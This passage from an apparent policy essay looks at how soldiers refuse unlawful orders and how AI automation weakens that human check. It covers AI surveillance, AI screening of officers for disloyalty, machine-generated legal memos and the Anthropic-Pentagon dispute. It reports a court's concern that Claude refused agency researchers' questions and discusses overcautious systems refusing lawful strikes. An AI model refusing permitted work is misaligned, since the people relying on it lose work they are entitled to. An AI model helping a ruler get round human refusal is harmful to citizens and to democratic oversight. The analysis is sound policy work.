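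On 5 January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have lowered his retired rank of Navy captain and reduced his pension. Hegseth wrote in a letter that Kelly had "undermined the chain of command" and "counseled disobedience" (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*). He pursued only Kelly because Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military, which, in Hegseth's view, left him under the Pentagon's jurisdiction (Fox News, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*).

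The administration's argument about discipline has some merit. Because orders are presumed lawful, a nineteen-year-old who took the video as permission to skip a Guard deployment might have been court-martialed, and none of the six people in the video would have been on trial with him. All six also belonged to one party, so troops who voted for the other could easily hear the message as an attack on their president. The message that worked in Oberfield's experiment was bipartisan.

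Kelly's lawyers answered that the six had only restated military law. They quoted the military's rules on patently illegal orders and a 2016 speech in which Hegseth said that the military wouldn't follow unlawful orders from its commander in chief. They seem to be right about the wording of the video. But troops who were told that the Constitution was under threat at home probably took the video as more than a summary of the Manual, and the lawmakers surely meant them to.

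Federal prosecutors in Washington tried to indict the lawmakers, but on 10 February 2026 the grand jury refused, which grand juries very rarely do. Two days later Judge Richard Leon, whom George W. Bush appointed, blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while his lawsuit continued. Leon wrote that courts had never applied the limits on serving members' speech to retired members, and that Hegseth had probably violated the First Amendment. Hegseth appealed and called Kelly's conduct sedition in an online post.

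At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three appeal judges seemed to side with Kelly, and the third, Karen Henderson, seemed sympathetic to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Judge Nina Pillard remarked that the Naval Academy teaches its students what Kelly had said. In mid-September the appeal was still pending and Leon's order was still in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

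The administration had lost at every stage by then, but the rulings offer little protection to people in uniform. Kelly won because he was retired, and Leon left in place the tighter limits on serving members. The dispute also hurt the administration, because each attempt to punish Kelly put the duty to refuse illegal orders back in the news.

### Measures that are harder to avoid

Training should start with the units a ruler is most likely to pick. Making his ten favourite units readier to refuse could ruin his plan, while training the other 30 matters only if he has to turn to them. In most countries, the favourites would include special forces, riot police, the presidential guard and the capital's garrison. These units are small and close-knit and often have their own instructors, so a general course for the whole force can easily miss them.

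Rotating people through these units would make it harder for a ruler to predict which ones would obey. It would also reduce the skill and trust that set these units apart, which an army might sensibly accept for riot police but not for hostage rescuers. Researchers should hide unit names in their results, because a future ruler could use a record of which companies refused an unlawful order in a field test to choose units more likely to obey.

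Training won't do much to change an officer who joined a brutal service to save his career. Giving him a decent alternative might help more. Scharpf and Gläßel point out that officers stuck in the middle ranks often lack the skills for well-paid civilian work. Decent pensions for officers passed over for promotion, and help learning a trade, would leave a ruler with fewer desperate officers to recruit. Nobody seems to have tested this, but these measures would be worth providing even if they didn't make recruitment harder.

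Legal advisers need protection for their jobs as well as for their advice. If they served fixed terms, and the secretary could remove them only by giving the legislature reasons, they could say no, as South Korea's counterintelligence lawyers did, without expecting to be fired that week. But a secretary might then be stuck for years with a lawyer who really is too cautious.

A board may be harder for a ruler to control than a single subordinate. In the United States, boards of officers choose whom to promote up to two-star general, though the president can strike names from their lists and nominates three- and four-star officers himself. The Pentagon strictly instructed panels of ordinary service members to force out transgender troops, but Navy and Marine Corps panels voted to keep them in nine of 12 cases, according to a press report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *Hegseth Barred Trans Troops*.

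Twelve cases are very few, and supporters of civilian control could reasonably object that these panels were defying a policy the Supreme Court had allowed to take effect. A board that can protect an honest colonel from a president who wants to stay in office can also protect her from one carrying out the programme he was elected on. The risk is smaller if the board only decides promotions, since it then has no say over whether anyone carries out the policy.

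Limiting parallel forces involves the hardest trade-off, because De Bruin's results imply that a second armed force protects an elected government from its generals, so abolishing it could make an ordinary coup easier. A better rule might keep the force but change whom it answers to. Italy's Carabinieri answer to the defence ministry as soldiers and to the interior ministry when they keep public order, so no single minister controls everything they do.

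Splitting control of a force between ministries does not guarantee that it won't be misused. Spain's Civil Guard answered to two ministries in February 1981, when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 of its men into parliament and held the deputies at gunpoint overnight. A legislature could also prohibit anyone from creating or enlarging an armed force by decree, and allow such a force into the parliament building only at the speaker's request. An officer sent there could then check whether the speaker had made the request.

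## What partial automation does to the human check

A ruler who can't find enough people willing to carry out a crackdown can use machines to reduce the number he needs, but machines are much better at some parts of the work than at others.

A president who wants to end mass protests in the capital and lock up the organisers needs enforcers to watch the opposition, work out who matters in it and plan the operation. They then have to control the crowds, make the arrests and guard the prisoners, while others bring in food and fuel and keep the equipment running.

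### Which jobs machines already do

Software has gone furthest in automating surveillance. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) points out that the American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Such records were of little use while people had to read them, but AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* adds that China has already used AI surveillance in repressing the Uyghurs.

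American forces also used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei's statement. Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026) reports that language models helped the United States process intelligence during operations in Venezuela and the Middle East, work that once took large teams of analysts.

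Physical work has changed less. In January 2026 China's army broadcast footage of a test in which one soldier directed 200 drones launched from several vehicles, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The test did not involve crowd control. Police in India dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers in 2024, but they still needed officers and barricades on the ground. No police force is known to use machines to make arrests.

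| Job | What machines do | Who is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Most of it | A few analysts |
| Identification | Much of it | Someone to approve the list |
| Planning | Assist | Commanders and staff officers |
| Crowd control | Watch, and drop gas | Lines of police |
| Arrest | Help find the person | Arrest teams |
| Guarding | Watch doors and fences | Guards |
| Supply | Help with scheduling | Drivers and loaders |
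| Maintenance | Flag some faults | Technicians |

Public accounts of military AI from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the first three jobs, so the lower rows are rougher.

Progress on the first three jobs can still reduce the number of people a ruler needs for the others. If software can find the 200 people who organise a protest, the ruler can send teams to their homes at night and may never have to clear 100,000 people from a square.

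### From seven units to three

In the earlier example of ten units that each refuse with probability 0.5, a ruler who needs seven to obey has a 0.17 chance of success. If machines cut the number of units he needs to three, his chance rises to 0.95, even though the soldiers are as willing to refuse as before.

| Units he needs, out of ten | His chance of success | Refusal rate officers must expect before they refuse |
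|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.17 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 79% |

The last column shows the decision of the officer who refuses if she thinks the power grab has less than a 36 percent chance of succeeding. If she expects half of her colleagues to refuse, she refuses when the ruler needs seven units and obeys when he needs three. When he needs only three, each unit would have to refuse with probability 0.85 to lower his chance of success back to 0.17.

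These figures assume that he can still ask all ten units. Automation helps him most when it leaves him more units to ask than he needs. If only three units can do the job and he needs all of them, his chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13, which is lower than when he needs seven out of ten.

The order in which machines take over the jobs therefore matters. Suppose a crackdown involves three separate jobs, each assigned to ten different units, seven of which must obey. The leader's chance of getting all three done is 0.005. If machines take over all of one job, it rises to 0.03, and if they take over two, it rises to 0.17, which was his starting chance in the simpler example. If machines take over surveillance and planning before arrests, as now seems likely, the people who make arrests will remain a serious obstacle for longer, unless better surveillance means he needs far fewer of them.

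Partial automation also changes who is left to refuse an order. A drone force needs operators, technicians who repair the aircraft and load the software, and commanders who assign the missions. A technician has an unusually good excuse for refusing, because she can ground an aircraft by reporting a fault and few people are qualified to contradict her. But courses on unlawful orders are usually designed for riflemen, and many technicians are civilian contractors who may never have sworn a military oath. To keep a human check, an army would have to teach technicians how their equipment could be used domestically and which orders they must not support.

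### Weakening refusal while people are still there

AI can help a ruler choose whom to send. Amodei warns that a powerful system reading billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" and help a government stamp them out. He was writing about whole populations, but soldiers would be easier to watch because the army already holds their records and runs many of the networks they use. The United States already runs automated checks on people with security clearances, looking for signs such as arrests and debts. An army has good reasons to look for spies, but a ruler could use the same data to look for officers who might refuse unlawful orders.

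The screening wouldn't have to be very accurate to help the ruler. Suppose half of 1,000 officers would refuse an unlawful order, and a system correctly flags 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others. If the ruler sets aside the 450 flagged officers, only 100 of the remaining 550, or 18 percent, would refuse. If he draws his ten commanders from that group and still needs seven to obey, his chance of success rises from 0.17 without screening to about 0.91. He also excludes 50 officers who would have obeyed, but that matters little if he has plenty of others.

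No army is known to have done this, and the accuracy figures are invented. Real officers would be harder to predict, since some decide only when they see the crowd and others would learn to sound loyal. But officers who think software is reading their messages will also stop telling each other their doubts. Each will then expect fewer colleagues to refuse, which would help the ruler.

A ruler could also use AI to make orders look lawful. Language models have become good at legal writing. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). A president whose lawyers object could keep asking a model for memos until he got an argument he liked, then attach a version to every unit's orders within minutes. A soldier has a duty to refuse only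 when the illegality is plain, and a confidently written memo full of citations makes it less plain. Still, no lawyer would have risked their career on such a memo, and an officer could reasonably ask who had signed it.

Distance from the victim may also make people less likely to refuse. DroneXL describes the person who gives the order and the weapon as "separated by layers of AI decision-making". In Milgram's baseline experiment, the victim was in another room, and 26 of 40 volunteers went to the highest shock. That number fell to 16 when he was in the same room, and to 12 when they had to hold his hand to a metal plate. In another version, somebody else gave the shocks while the volunteer did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 carried on to the end. A technician who updates a drone's software is in much the same position as the volunteers in that version.

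Drone operators are a partial exception, because they may watch a person on a screen for days and see what the missile does. But an operator directing 200 aircraft can't watch many people that closely.

### Advice and records

The same tools could help a soldier who has doubts. On the night South Korea's president declared martial law, a private could in principle have used his phone to ask an AI legal assistant whether the constitution let the president close the Assembly. A good assistant would have pointed out that the martial law clause gives the president no power to restrict the Assembly, and suggested what to ask the lieutenant. Seven legal officers at the Counterintelligence Command did something similar, but most units that night had no lawyer available.

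The private would need a working phone and a reason to trust the answer. An army-supplied assistant could log his question, and whoever controls it could change its answers. An outside service would be safer in that respect, but the authorities could block it, and it might be wrong. An answer that only pointed him to the text of the constitution would be easiest to check.

Records are a more dependable benefit, because an order given through software leaves a record of its wording, time and author by default. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published in 2026, recommends logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records, which officials can't simply delete. It also proposes that software flag suspicious requests to a court or a congressional committee. Contracts currently often forbid AI companies to keep any data from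 government customers, so there might be no copy outside the government.

Logs could also show who hesitated. A commander who saw that a planner had asked the system three times whether an operation was legal could leave that planner out of the next one. Sending the flags outside the executive reduces that danger, but a ruler can still keep the most incriminating order out of the system by giving it by telephone.

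### Who can say no to ten million drones

Amodei's essay makes a case for keeping people in a position to refuse. He argues that autocracies have been limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. Democracies have safeguards against using their forces on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. He fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee such weapons.

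In an interview recorded on 27 February 2026 (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), Amodei imagined 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group and said that the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". Business Today reported the warning again in March and contrasted soldiers, who can question or refuse unlawful commands, with drones, which carry them out automatically.

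Amodei thinks democracies may need such weapons because their adversaries will have them, so he doesn't want to ban them. The newsletter Nonzero makes this point against admirers who thought he opposed the weapons. He also sells AI to armies, so he has a commercial interest in where the limits are set.

When he gave the interview, his company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over those limits. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with nobody involved. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to end the company's contract, designate it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over its products. Amodei refused, and Hegseth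 announced the supply chain designation that Friday.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). But he said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told Pirate Wires that he couldn't know every exception in advance for a department of three million people. He also accused the company of trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws" through the document that sets out Claude's values (Fortune, 2026).

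Michael has a point about who should set the rules. Nobody elected Anthropic, and Amodei told CBS that having a private company and the Pentagon argue over this was not a long-term solution and that Congress should act. But the Pentagon's assurances leave gaps. Buying people's data in bulk is mostly legal, so "all lawful purposes" would include analysing it. The rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which, as Forethought notes, the department could rescind at any time.

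Anthropic sued on 9 March. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the department had acted unlawfully under one statute, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under another. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found that fear reasonable and said that the company's motives didn't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they had "no reason to doubt" its noble intentions.

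On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

Amodei said that, as far as he knew, nobody in the forces had run into either limit. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon was planning a power grab. But a government that wanted fewer refusals could choose among AI suppliers, much as a ruler chooses among units. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts.

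### Machines that refuse

Lawmakers could instead require all government AI, whichever company makes it, to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, should serve their users only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and treat the law only as a risk to manage.

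"Law-Following AI" argues that the case for requiring AI systems to obey the law is strongest in government. Immunity and pardons often protect officials who break the law, so the threat of punishment is weak, and a machine doesn't fear prison or disgrace. The paper would make agencies show that a system follows the law before using it. It doesn't ask for perfect obedience to every statute, and it treats constitutional and criminal law as the most important.

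In theory, a law-following system would suit both sides of the Anthropic dispute quite well. It would do everything lawful that the Pentagon asked, and its rules would come from legislators, not a company. But it wouldn't refuse to analyse legally purchased data, and the Pentagon would still have to accept a system that sometimes refused requests.

An AI system could have more legal information than the soldier at the door of parliament, since it could look up whether a state of emergency suspends the legislature. But it would still depend on people for the facts, as the Turkish conscripts did when their officers told them they were going on an exercise. Researchers also don't yet know how to show that its legal reasoning is reliable. At the 2025 workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge, participants pointed out that tests made for one country's law may reveal little about how a system handles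 another's, and that the quality of a legal argument is partly a matter of opinion.

If an overly cautious system refuses a lawful strike while troops are under fire, soldiers may die, and an army that had seen this happen even once would want to remove the rule. Forethought calls deciding where to set the limits a "tough line-drawing exercise" and suggests starting with minimal ones, such as not helping to stage a coup. South Korea considered a similarly short list of forbidden orders for its soldiers. Minimal limits would interfere much less with fighting a war than broad ones, but a president could try to get around them by presenting a coup as something else.

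The hardest objection concerns who decides what the law is. A machine could be designed to predict how a court would rule, but if a leader had spent years filling the courts with loyalists, it would accurately predict that they would approve the leader's orders. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order making his and the attorney general's opinions on legal questions binding on executive branch employees. A government could give its machines the same instruction, and they would then follow the president's interpretation of the law.

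Machines also lack the variety that makes a human force hard to predict. Ten units with ten commanders might split, but ten drone squadrons running the same model will probably all refuse or all obey. This is an advantage if the model's rule for refusing orders is good, because no squadron's refusal depends on another refusing first. But anyone who can alter the model can change how all ten squadrons respond at once.

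Forethought also suggests rules for autonomous weapons that keep several people involved, including a cap on the force that any one person can command. If each operator could control at most 200 drones, the number in the Chinese test, Amodei's 10 million would need 50,000 operators. A cap that low would defeat much of the purpose of buying the drones, and Forethought prefers safeguards that only slightly reduce military capability. A cap of 10,000 drones would still require 1,000 operators.

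Another proposal requires several people to authorise a mission. If a weapon needed approval from three independent officials who each refuse with probability 0.5, a ruler would get approval about 13 percent of the time. If he instead needed any three willing units out of ten, each with the same chance of refusing, he would succeed about 95 percent of the time. He would do much better with the officials if he appointed all three, so at least one should belong to the legislature or a court. The requirement could apply only to missions at home, so that it wouldn't slow the army's response to a foreign attack. Geofencing, which prevents a weapon from working in certain places, could keep armed drones away from parliament. Both limits are partly software, and the technicians who maintain them would have to refuse an order to remove them.
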